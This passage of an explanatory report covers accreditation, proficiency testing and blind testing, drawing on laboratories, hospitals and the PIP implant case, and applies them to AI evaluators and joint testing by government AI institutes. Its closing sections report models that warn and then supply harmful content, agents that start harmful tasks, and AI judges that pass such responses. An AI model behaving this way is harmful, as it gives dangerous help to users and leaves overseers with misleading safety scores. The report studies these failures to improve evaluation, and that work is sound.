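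The rules on independence are stricter than those on experience. A certifier may not advise its 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits, whatever the service is called. It may not outsource the certification work. It also needs insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to its clients' revenue. These rules address the conflict Desai described, in which a firm assesses controls it helped to design, but the client may still choose and pay the certifier.

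ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to ask, before the audit, whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot audit the management system properly without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the holder to label its products. If a hospital sees a 42001 logo on the triage assistant's packaging, the vendor is using its certification in a way the certificate does not authorise.

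Certifiers accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 are no longer rare. By March 2026, BSI had this accreditation from UKAS, ANAB and the Dutch accreditor RvA, and described itself as the first certifier to hold all three. UKAS's first group of accredited certifiers also included Intertek, LRQA, NQA and Schellman. All of these accreditations are for auditing management systems, so they don't show that a firm can test a model for dangerous capabilities. A buyer who wants evidence of that ability would need to see an accreditation whose scope lists the tests.

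### Do accredited laboratories and hospitals perform better?

The most detailed evidence comes from laboratories that test tumours for genetic changes that determine whether certain cancer drugs will help a patient. In *Accreditation, setting and experience as indicators to assure quality*, Tack, Schuuring and colleagues (2018) analysed results from 2010 to 2016 from a programme in which the European Society of Pathology repeatedly sent samples to laboratories and scored their answers. They also looked up which laboratories were accredited at the time.

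Accredited laboratories made 45% fewer errors than other laboratories when testing EGFR, a gene that guides lung cancer treatment, and their odds of scoring at least 90% were 1.7 times as high. On NRAS, which laboratories began testing for in 2013, accredited ones made 47% fewer errors in the first two years. Over four years the difference was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the other laboratories had learned from experience. Accredited laboratories had the lower error rate in all seven main comparisons, some of which overlapped, but only the EGFR difference was statistically significant.

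In two comparisons, accredited laboratories failed to reach a conclusive result about twice as often as the others, but in another they failed far less often. Tack and colleagues suggest that on one of these tests the accredited laboratories were more careful about reporting a firm answer. On tests of KRAS, a gene that guides treatment for bowel cancer, laboratories made 28% fewer errors with each step up in the number of samples they tested a year, for example from 10–99 to 100–249. A hospital choosing an AI evaluator might learn as much from asking how many similar evaluations the evaluator has done as from asking whether it is accredited.

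A laboratory's accreditation seemed to matter even when it didn't cover the gene being tested. On EGFR, the researchers found no significant difference between laboratories accredited for that gene and laboratories accredited only for other work. This could mean that accreditation instils habits that carry over to new tests, which would be encouraging for AI, where most tests are new. It could also mean that well-run laboratories are more likely to seek accreditation.

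This second possibility weakens nearly all the research on accreditation. Suppose there are 100 good laboratories with an error rate of 2% and 100 poor ones with an error rate of 6%. If 80 of the good ones and 20 of the poor ones are accredited, the accredited group averages 2.8% and the rest average 5.2%. The accredited laboratories make 46% fewer errors, about the same gap as for EGFR, even though accreditation has not improved any laboratory.

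A hospital choosing a laboratory can use the difference between accredited and unaccredited laboratories whatever its cause, because an accredited laboratory is still more likely to be good. But a regulator considering making accreditation compulsory needs to know the cause. If accreditation only identifies good laboratories and doesn't improve them, forcing poor ones to obtain it will add costs without reducing errors, unless the accreditor turns them away.

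Smaller studies are less favourable to accreditation. *External Quality Assessment of Molecular Testing for HLA-B\*58:01 Allele in Shanghai* found no significant difference between accredited and non-accredited laboratories that test for a particular gene variant. Nearly all did well, which left little room for a difference to appear. Previous practice mattered more. In the first round, all 13 laboratories that had taken part in earlier exercises got the best score, compared with one of four newcomers. *Organisation of Multi-Mycotoxin Proficiency Tests*, a study of laboratories that look for fungal toxins, found that both accredited and non-accredited methods gave good results. The study's explanation is that many non-accredited laboratories work to much the same standards.

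Hospital accreditation has a larger literature, with patients' survival as the outcome. A 2021 review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five reported no benefit, and none found overall harm. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* describes a Danish study in which patients were less likely to die within 30 days at hospitals that complied closely with accreditation standards, but just as likely to need readmission. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals, but only for those they had measured.

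Studying the same hospitals before and after accreditation avoids comparing good hospitals with bad ones. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* did this in South Korea and found that deaths from heart attacks and strokes within 30 days fell significantly after accreditation. But treatment for both conditions may have improved over the same period for other reasons, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate those improvements from the effect of accreditation.

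The choice of accreditor seems to matter little, at least among American hospitals. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals accredited by DNV with those accredited by the Joint Commission on 24 outcomes in 2026, and found a significant difference in only one, deaths from heart failure. With 24 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result.

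Accredited organisations are probably somewhat better than unaccredited ones, and accreditation may improve some of them. The evidence is weaker than advocates of accreditation suggest, but it leans in their favour. It is strongest where a test is new and staff have not yet learned from their mistakes. None of these studies covers AI evaluators, and all concern fields in which someone could establish the right answer or count deaths.

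### The PIP breast implants

The studies contain little about deliberate fraud, which accreditation and certification handle less well than carelessness. According to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015), about 300,000 women in 65 countries received silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). To sell them in the EU, PIP needed approval from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess regulated products. Manufacturers could choose their notified body, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier.

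TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004, after the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also examined PIP's design file, which specified a silicone gel from the American supplier NuSil. It issued a certificate less than three weeks after PIP applied. But PIP had been filling implants with a different, unapproved gel since October 2002.

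TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit in advance. It never ordered an examination of the implants. When PIP's staff learned that an audit was coming, they hid the unapproved gel and removed purchases of it from the company's computer records. But they did not alter the records of NuSil purchases, which showed that PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation the same month, and criminal courts later convicted its managers of fraud.

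Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. She lost twice, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. It must be alert, however, and once there is evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that a notified body's role in the procedure is to protect patients, but left the conditions under which patients could claim damages from it to national law.

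National courts then reached opposite conclusions about the same factory. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that claimants lost in more than 240 decisions in Germany and that Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts also rejected claims.

In France, a commercial court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, and the country's highest civil court overturned that ruling in 2018. In February 2021 the Aix court held the company liable in a related case. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed a provisional award of €3,000 for each, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). Three months later a Paris court also found the company liable, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. In 2023 the Aix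 court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to their lawyers, quoted in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

The highest court, the Cour de cassation, ruled again in May 2023 in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). It upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. But it set aside the order for TÜV Rheinland to pay for all the harm since April 2001, because the fraud began only in late 2002 and the auditors could not have noticed the missing gel before their visit in November 2004. It sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon.

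The French and German courts disagreed partly about the facts. The German appeal court saw no grounds for suspicion, so it considered regular announced visits sufficient. The German judges also assumed that TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records, whereas the French courts found that its auditors had checked the purchasing department at audits from November 2004 onwards. On the French courts' account, the auditors had access to the evidence, and their duty to be alert required them to follow it up with an unannounced visit or a call to the supplier.

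In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says in its defence that PIP deceived it with extensive false documentation, that its job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures and not to test finished products, and that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim of the fraud. The company also argued in court that the reported rupture rate of PIP's implants, about 0.04%, was in line with other manufacturers' until late 2009.

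Periodic audits depend on companies mostly showing auditors what they really do, but without these audits even honest manufacturers would go unchecked. Regulators can also repair a scheme after it fails. The European Commission later recommended benchmarks for unannounced audits, in a text that Lexaris reproduces, to address shortcomings in notified bodies' work.

Yet comparing the amount of gel PIP bought with the number of implants it made would have exposed the company, without any chemistry or laboratory work. AI auditors can make similar comparisons. If the triage vendor says physicians reviewed 5,000 serious errors last year, the auditor can ask how many hours of physicians' time the vendor paid for. The auditor should also confirm that the model in use is the one in the file, because a developer can replace a model far more easily than a factory can change its gel.

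## How proficiency testing checks testers against known answers

Proficiency testing checks a laboratory's answers, whereas an accreditor looks mostly at its staff, documents and methods. An organiser sends items to many laboratories, each laboratory reports what it finds, and the organiser scores the reports against criteria it set in advance. Someone who knows no chemistry can still read the score. The European programme whose results Tack and colleagues analysed was a proficiency test for laboratories that examine tumours. Medical laboratories often call this kind of testing external quality assessment, or EQA.

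Two international standards describe how to run a proficiency test. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organiser, so that an accreditor can assess the organiser much as it assesses a laboratory. ISO 13528 gives the statistical methods.

### One round, step by step

Suppose an organiser wants to know how accurately 40 laboratories measure lead in drinking water. It dissolves a weighed quantity of lead in a tank of purified water to reach 50 micrograms per litre, and fills 60 bottles from the tank. It also sets the scatter it will tolerate in the results at a standard deviation of 4 micrograms per litre.

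Before posting the bottles, the organiser checks that they are alike, or homogeneous. Organisers commonly pick ten bottles at random and measure each one twice. Two readings from the same bottle show how much the measurement itself varies, so any further variation must come from differences between bottles. Organisers usually want the standard deviation between bottles to be no more than 0.3 times the one used for scoring, which is 1.2 micrograms here.

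They also check stability, because lead can stick to the walls of a bottle. They keep some bottles until after the deadline, and may leave others in the heat for a few days to imitate a delayed parcel, then measure them all again. Without these checks, a careful laboratory could fail because its bottle was different from everyone else's.

Some test items are much harder to make alike than bottles of water. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) examines a 2023 test in which firearms examiners compared bullets to judge whether the same gun had fired them. A member of the committee that investigated the test had bought two sets for one laboratory. The same guns had fired both sets, but only one set had marks clear enough for a definite answer. Two equally skilled examiners could therefore have given different answers just because they received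 different sets.

Once the bottles pass, the organiser posts one to each laboratory with instructions and a deadline. The laboratory should handle the bottle like any other sample and report its result, sometimes with an estimate of the uncertainty. After the deadline, the organiser checks for blunders such as a result in the wrong unit, scores the results, and sends each laboratory its score with a summary of everyone's results. The College of American Pathologists' *Proficiency Testing Participant Summary and Evaluation Resource* describes reports that also plot a laboratory's results from the last three mailings, which can reveal a gradual drift.

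A laboratory with a poor score has to find out why, and the cause may have affected its ordinary work too. *Behind the scenes of EQA* (Buchta, De la Salle and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO 15189, the standard for medical laboratories, requires the laboratory to assess whether the fault matters for patients. If it does, the laboratory must consider reviewing and correcting earlier results, and tell the doctors who received them where appropriate. An accreditor or regulator may also impose penalties.

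### Where the right answer comes from

The score depends on the assigned value, the value that the organiser treats as the right answer. Organisers have several ways to set it.

| Source | How the organiser obtains the value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Adds a known amount of the substance to the item | Works only for items that the organiser can make to order |
| Reference laboratory | Has one laboratory measure the item with a highly accurate method | No such method exists for many tests, and an error by that laboratory affects every score |
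| Expert group | Combines the results of laboratories with good records | The experts may share a bias |
| Participants' consensus | Takes the average or most common answer of everyone in the round | Most participants may be wrong |

In a draft revision of ISO 13528, ISO (2013) allowed both independent values and consensus values derived from participants' results, but advised that independent ones generally have advantages. A consensus value costs little to obtain and works well when participants make unrelated errors, because results that are too high and too low cancel out, but it works badly when most participants make the same mistake.

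Suppose 32 of the 40 laboratories buy the same test kit, and the kit reads 12 micrograms too high. They all report 62 for water that contains 50, while the other eight use a better method and report 50. If the organiser uses the median result as the assigned value, that value will be 62. The 32 laboratories get perfect scores, and the eight accurate ones fail because their results are 12 micrograms below the assigned value. Some of them may then switch to the faulty kit.

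The 2023 firearms test shows how much the error rate can depend on which answers count as correct. Collaborative Testing Services, the company that ran it, sent examiners a set of bullets from a known gun and four bullets to compare with them. None of the four came from that gun. One was easy to rule out because it came from a different type of gun. On the other three, examiners wrongly reported a match in 19% of their answers, ruled out the gun in 32%, and answered "inconclusive" in 48%. The company accepted "inconclusive" as correct because it was the most common answer. Under that rule, 19% of these answers were errors, but 68% would have been errors if only ruling out the gun had counted as correct.

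Neither figure is clearly the right measure of the examiners' skill. "Inconclusive" may have been the best answer for anyone who received badly marked bullets, and penalising it could push examiners to guess. But if examiners can always avoid an error by declining to answer, a weak examiner can score well. Scurich and Albright suggest asking examiners to state their confidence in each judgment, which would show whether they can tell easy comparisons from hard ones.

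Medical organisers often use a narrower consensus, comparing a laboratory only with others that use the same instrument. An organiser may have to process blood so that it survives the post, and some instruments can react differently to processed blood than to fresh blood. Comparing all the instruments together would then penalise laboratories for a peculiarity of the sample. But a comparison within one group cannot reveal that the instrument itself gives patients wrong results. Buchta and colleagues therefore favour samples that behave like patients' samples, with values set by a reference method. Determining whether the laboratory or the method caused an error also requires a different kind of comparison between laboratories.

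### Turning a result into a score

Most schemes for numerical results use a z score:

z = (x − assigned value) ÷ standard deviation for proficiency assessment

Here x is the laboratory's result, and the standard deviation for proficiency assessment is the scatter that the organiser decided to tolerate. If a laboratory reports 59 micrograms when the assigned value is 50 and the standard deviation is 4, its score is (59 − 50) ÷ 4 = 2.25. By the usual convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score beyond 3 in either direction calls for action, and a score between 2 and 3 in either direction, like this laboratory's, is a warning.

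A single warning is weak evidence against a laboratory. If a laboratory has no consistent bias and its results scatter with a standard deviation of 4, about 4.6% of its scores will fall outside ±2 by chance, but only about 0.3% outside ±3. Over 20 results, it has about a 61% chance of at least one score outside ±2. Two warnings in a row are more worrying, especially if both results are too high or both are too low.

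The organiser's choice of standard deviation matters as much as the assigned value. With a standard deviation of 9, the same result of 59 would score only 1. An organiser that calculates the standard deviation from the participants' results will therefore be lenient when the participants as a whole perform badly. ISO's draft recommends a consistent figure that reflects what users need the measurement for. For example, if a water company has to detect a change of 10 micrograms, the organiser should not relax its limits even if most laboratories cannot detect that change.

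Organisers use zeta and En scores when they also want to check a laboratory's claims about its own uncertainty. A zeta score divides the error by the combined uncertainty of the laboratory's result and the assigned value. Suppose the assigned value is uncertain by 0.5 micrograms, and two laboratories both report 59, an error of 9. The first states an uncertainty of 2 and gets a zeta score of about 4.4, which shows that it badly overstated its accuracy. The second states an uncertainty of 6 and scores about 1.5. It gave a realistic uncertainty, but its measurement may be too imprecise to be useful, so an organiser may report z and zeta scores together.

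En scores work similarly but use wider margins of uncertainty, which usually cover about 95% of plausible values. A score between −1 and 1 means the error is within the margin the laboratory claimed. En scores are common in calibration, where customers pay for a stated uncertainty as well as a measurement.

### The American rules for clinical laboratories

The United States requires proficiency testing for most kinds of clinical laboratory work under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Laboratories that perform only the simplest tests are exempt. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, enforces the rules, which appear in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

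For most tests, an approved organiser must send at least five samples per round and hold at least three rounds a year, according to eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty*. For yes-or-no answers, and for identifying bacteria and viruses, the right answer is the one given by at least 80% of ten or more "referee" laboratories, or by at least 80% of all participants. Referee laboratories must have had satisfactory scores for at least a year. The organiser must try both methods before deciding that a sample is too ambiguous to grade.

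The eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories Performing Tests* sets the usual pass mark at 80%, or four samples out of five, but requires 100% for blood typing and for matching donated blood to patients, where one mistake can kill. A laboratory that skips a round without an accepted excuse scores zero. People who read Pap smears, which are tests for cervical cancer, take an individual test every year and must score at least 90% on ten slides. Anyone who fails three times in a row must stop reading slides until they complete 35 hours of training and pass another test.

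Under the regulations, a laboratory's performance is "unsatisfactory" if it fails one round and "unsuccessful" if it fails two in a row or two out of three consecutive rounds. After a first unsuccessful performance, CMS may order training or technical help instead of imposing sanctions, according to eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements*. It can impose sanctions immediately if patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory has not shown that it is fixing the problem, or the laboratory has a poor record. The sanctions include fines, monitoring at the laboratory's expense, loss of payments from Medicare (the federal health programme for older people), and suspension or revocation of the laboratory's certificate. A laboratory suspended for failing must wait at least six months and pass two consecutive rounds before CMS will consider letting it resume the test.

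Other rules try to make the score represent ordinary work. The staff who normally perform the test must handle the proficiency samples alongside patients' samples, using the same methods and number of repeats. The analyst and the laboratory's director sign a statement that staff did so. A laboratory may belong to several schemes, but it must name in advance the one that counts and stay with it for a year, so it cannot pick the scheme with the best results afterwards.

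Laboratories may not discuss results with one another before the deadline or send a test sample to another laboratory, even if they would normally send a patient's sample there for confirmation. A laboratory that receives another laboratory's test sample must report it. CMS imposes the harshest penalty on a laboratory that intentionally sends out a test sample and reports the other laboratory's result as its own, or that is caught a second time sending samples out. It revokes the laboratory's certificate for at least a year and bars its owner and operator from running any certified laboratory for at least as long, although some owners can get an exemption for their other laboratories.

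CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing* (2024) describes the first update to the testing rules since 1992. CMS added 29 substances to the compulsory list, removed five and revised many of the limits, and organisers put the changes into practice on January 1, 2025. The additions include troponin, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks, and haemoglobin A1c, which they use to monitor diabetes. Neither was a routine test before 1992. For three decades, the compulsory scheme left out some of the tests that became most important, partly because every change to the list requires a new regulation.

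Private organisers can set stricter limits than the law does. The College of American Pathologists grades haemoglobin A1c results against both the federal limit of 8% either side of the assigned value and its own limit of 6%. A result that is 7% too high therefore meets the federal limit but fails the College's. A buyer who hears that a laboratory "passed" should ask which limit it had to meet.

### What a pass is worth

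A pass is evidence that a laboratory could get the right answers on those items on that day, but with only five samples the evidence is weak. A laboratory that gets one sample in five wrong still has a 74% chance of passing a round with an 80% pass mark. Over a year of three rounds, it has only about a 17% chance of failing often enough to be classed as unsuccessful. A laboratory that gets one sample in 20 wrong will almost never be classed as unsuccessful under the same rules. The scheme therefore rarely penalizes competent laboratories but is slow to catch mediocre ones, so a buyer learns much more from several years of scores than from the latest pass.

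A test's difficulty also limits what a buyer can infer from the results. Scurich and Albright report that firearms tests usually produce error rates of 1% or less, and that the president of Collaborative Testing Services acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. Laboratories buy the tests and must pass them to keep their accreditation, so they have little reason to prefer a hard one. An easy test can identify examiners who lack basic skills but cannot distinguish adequate examiners from excellent ones.

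A pass also doesn't show that the laboratory is diligent or independent. Staff who know that a sample is a test have good reason to be careful with it, even if they are careless with routine samples. The organiser also has no stake in whether the water contains 50 micrograms of lead or 30, whereas a paying client may badly want the lower number. Similarly, an AI evaluator could find every fault that an organiser had planted in a model, but still leave an embarrassing fault out of its report to a developer. Those who rely on such reports need other safeguards against omissions, such as rules on who appoints and pays the evaluator.

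### Testers do better when they know they are being tested

An institution can test diligence by disguising the test as ordinary work. Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985), in *Crisis in Drug Testing*, reported a blind study of 13 laboratories that screened urine for 262 methadone clinics, which treat people addicted to opioids. The US Centers for Disease Control prepared samples with known contents, and the clinics submitted them as if they came from patients. The table gives the best and worst laboratory results for each drug.

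| Drug | Samples with the drug that the laboratory missed | Samples without the drug that it reported as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Barbiturates | 11–94% | 0–6% |
| Amphetamines | 19–100% | 0–37% |
| Methadone | 0–33% | 0–66% |
| Cocaine | 0–100% | 0–6% |
| Codeine | 0–100% | 0–7% |
| Morphine | 5–100% | 0–10% |

At least one laboratory missed every sample that contained cocaine, while another missed none. Many laboratories could not detect drugs at the concentrations their contracts specified. Hansen, Caudill and Boone concluded that laboratories seemed to take more care with samples they knew were tests.

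Open tests of drug screening from the same period had much better results. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that accuracy was usually 90% to 95% among about 350 laboratories in one national programme, and 94.9% among 465 laboratories in another. Secrecy may not explain all of this large gap, because the open programmes tested different laboratories, most or all of which had volunteered, and probably used different samples.

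Forensic laboratories provide a closer comparison. In a national study in 1977, organisers sent laboratories some samples openly as tests and disguised others as routine work. The laboratories missed more true matches and reported more false ones on the disguised samples, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019). Equipment has improved since then, but that does not remove the incentive to take extra care with a known test.

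Laboratories can improve their scores without obviously cheating. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (2025) describes laboratories that measure a test sample several times and report the average, although they measure ordinary samples only once. In the lead example, if a careless laboratory's single measurements scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 6, about 18% of them would score outside ±2. If the laboratory averaged four measurements, fewer than 1% of its reported results would. The paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that some laboratories stop other work and recalibrate their instruments when a test sample arrives. CLIA forbids such special treatment, but inspectors would struggle to detect it if the staff had signed the statement and kept tidy records.

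### Houston's blind programme

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which tests evidence mainly for the city's police, has run blind tests of its analysts since September 2015. Accreditation already required them to take open tests. Houston Forensic Science Center (2016), which announced an expansion of the blind programme, said that analysts in every American crime laboratory knew when they were taking the required tests.

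The centre's quality staff, who work separately from the analysts, invent a case with a false name, date of birth and offence. For a drink-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the supplier's label, and seal the tubes in a standard police kit. The case then enters the police evidence system with a real case number. Several officers let the staff submit requests in their names, and the staff warn the named officer in case an analyst calls with a question. By 2018, the centre aimed to make about 5% of its cases blind tests.

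Hundl and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at the centre, reported results up to the end of 2018. The staff had submitted 973 blind cases and the analysts had completed 901, all satisfactorily. Analysts recognised 51 as tests. These results are much more convincing than 901 passes on open tests would be. But most of the cases involved blood alcohol or seized drugs. The firearms section completed only 25 ordinary blind cases, and a perfect score on 25 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%.

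Some imperfect work was also rated "satisfactory". In one case an analyst captured only part of the text messages on a phone, and in another a supervisor and an analyst both missed a request to check for fingerprints. The centre changed its procedures after each case. *Blind testing in firearms*, which covers the firearms cases up to June 2021, again reports no unsatisfactory results, but examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite true answer.

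The organiser can make mistakes too. An analyst once reported methamphetamine and cocaine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the quality staff had contaminated the sample while preparing it.

Disguising the cases was one of the hardest parts. Analysts spotted handwriting that was too neat for a police officer, several blood kits with consecutive case numbers, and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner recognized a test because the gun "smelled familiar", though she had never examined it before. The staff began to write more messily, sometimes with the wrong hand, and got drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy. Analysts who spot a test win a coffee-shop gift card, and those who wrongly flag a real case as a test pay a dollar. This encourages them to report flaws in the disguise, but it also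 keeps them on the lookout for tests and may make them more careful than they would otherwise be.

The materials for blind tests cost little more than ordinary proficiency tests. In 2018 the centre spent about $30,000 on supplies for blind cases, nearly all of it on blood samples, and about $28,000 on open tests from outside suppliers. Staff time probably costs more. Five people helped run the programme, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff, but do not report salaries.

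The tests cannot cover some parts of the work. The staff cannot put invented DNA profiles into the national database, so the DNA tests stop at analysis and interpretation. Fingerprint tests have to use property crimes and other non-violent offences, because prints from more serious cases would go to state and national databases that hold the staff's real prints. The programme also depends on the police, who supply the case numbers, much of the material and the officers' names. An outside organiser testing an AI evaluator blind would need similar help from a developer or another of the evaluator's real clients, who would have to keep the test secret.

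## How interlaboratory comparison separates a bad laboratory from a bad method

When a laboratory fails a proficiency test, the organiser assumes that the laboratory made a mistake. That is fair only if competent laboratories using the same method get similar answers. If they don't, a low score may only mean that the laboratory and the organiser made different reasonable choices. Chemists therefore study a method before they judge the laboratories that use it. They send the same material to several laboratories, ask each to follow the same written procedure, and measure how much the results vary.

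ISO 5725, the international standard for these studies, separates two kinds of scatter. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same person measures the same material again with the same method and equipment, within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories, with different staff and equipment, apply the same method to the same material. The standard connects the two through their variances (a variance is the square of a standard deviation):

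reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

Repeatability variance is the variation in results that remains when a test is repeated under the same conditions. Between-laboratory variance comes from consistent differences between laboratories, such as one laboratory always reporting slightly high results.

### Five evaluators and one model

Suppose five evaluators each run 100 tasks on the same model, whose true success rate is 50%. They report success rates of 35%, 44%, 50%, 58% and 66%. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 percentage points, but the standard deviation of these results is 12. Subtracting the variances (144 − 25 = 119) and taking the square root leaves a standard deviation of about 11 points, which comes from differences between the evaluators, such as their prompts, tools, scoring and effort.

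Even with just five evaluators, chance alone would spread the results this widely only about once in 8,000 exercises. With longer tests of 10,000 tasks per evaluator, chance would contribute only half a point, but the evaluators would still differ by about 11 points.

Suppose an organiser fails every evaluator whose result is more than 10 points from 50%. If chance were the only source of error, fewer than 5% of evaluators would fail. With a standard deviation of 12, about 40% would fail, and two of these five do. Those two may have done careless work, or they may have followed instructions that never specified which tools to give the model.

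The organiser can get a better estimate of repeatability by asking each evaluator to run the whole test twice. The 5-point figure is calculated as if the model had an even chance of solving every task. If the model instead always solved half the tasks and never solved the other half, an evaluator would get exactly 50% on every run of the same test.

| Pattern in the results | Likely cause | What the organiser can do |
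|---|---|---|
| Four evaluators agree, and the fifth differs from them on both runs | The fifth evaluator's work | Examine that evaluator's records |
| Each evaluator's two runs agree, but the evaluators differ widely | A method that leaves important choices open | Specify those choices and repeat the study |
| Each evaluator's two runs differ widely | A noisy method | Use more tasks or more attempts at each |
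| All the evaluators agree on a wrong figure | A bias in the method | Compare the results with an independently known answer |

Comparing evaluators with one another cannot reveal a flaw in a method they all use, just as comparing 32 laboratories that use the same faulty lead test kit cannot reveal that the kit is faulty. The organiser needs a test with a known answer, which for AI could be a model with planted flaws.

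### Government institutes compare their results

Government AI institutes began comparing their test results in October 2024, through what was then the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. One test was GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but Singapore measured 89.9% accuracy, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%.

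The institutes shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and to how many tokens (words or parts of words) they let the model write. They could not have found these causes without the logs. After they fixed the code, Singapore's result rose to 96.2%, which lowered the model's measured error rate from one problem in ten to about one in 26.

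The institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. They reported F1 scores, which penalise both missing and extra words in an answer.

| Institute | Instructions to the model | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic, with no examples | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Basic, with four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning but no examples | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

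The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, more than ten times the uncertainty that the UK or the US stated for its own result. Each institute could therefore have reported a precise figure without showing that another competent team would get a very different one. But three results are too few to estimate between-laboratory variance well, and the institutes were not trying to follow a single method.

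None of the three scores is wrong, because a model's score depends partly on how the evaluator asks the questions, whereas a bottle of water contains the same amount of lead whichever instrument measures it. If a regulator wants to know what the model can do at its best, the American score is the most informative. An organiser who treated the median, 77.5, as the right answer would mark the American score as 5 points too high, even though the US drew out more of the model's ability. Consensus values are therefore risky in tests of capability, where poor prompts and tight limits mostly push scores down. But an organiser cannot simply trust the highest score, because some errors push scores up, for example when a model finds the answers online.

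### The effect of the grader

The second exercise, reported by the network in February 2025, shows how much a result can depend on who grades it. Institutes from nine members, including Japan, Kenya and France, took part. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with potentially harmful requests in ten languages. An AI judge graded the responses, and then people who knew each language did the same. The judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and most often in Japanese, at 18.9%.

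On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, the AI judge rated 41 of the first model's responses unacceptable. The human graders rejected the same 41 and another 40. For the second model, the judge rejected 11 responses and the humans rejected 30. The judge and the humans graded the same responses, so the change of grader alone roughly doubled one model's failure rate and nearly tripled the other's. The humans could see the judge's verdicts, which probably made them more likely to agree with it, so blind grading might have produced an even larger gap.

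Most disagreements arose when a model gave a warning and then supplied harmful content. The judge often accepted the warning as sufficient. Human graders also sometimes disagreed with one another. The French and English graders, for instance, reached different verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright protection because they disagreed about whether the answers gave enough detail to act on.

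Repeating the test would not have exposed this problem. Singapore ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, and the institutes judged the results consistent enough to analyse a single run. An evaluator who reruns a test with the same lenient judge can get results that are consistently too favourable.

The gap between judges and humans was larger in the third exercise, which tested AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps). In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, two AI judges disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the second exercise because the models and tasks differed, but agents do give graders more to disagree about.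 For example, some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask the user a question. Humans failed them for starting, while some of the judges passed them because they had not finished.

### Changing one setting at a time

The third exercise also included a controlled study of how the test set-up affects scores. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that British, Australian and EU teams gave two open models hacking puzzles from two collections, Intercode and the much harder Cybench. The models made ten attempts at each puzzle. The teams then changed one setting at a time. The table shows the results for Intercode's 79 puzzles.

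| Change | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Add instructions to reason in a chain of thought | Success fell from 67.5% to 62.0% | Success fell from 56.5% to 55.6% |
| Add instructions to reason step by step, with an example | Success fell from 67.5% to 62.8% | Success fell from 56.5% to 50.8% |
| Raise the temperature, which makes output more random, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Average score fell by 39% | Little change |
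| Double the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens | Almost no gain | Almost no gain |

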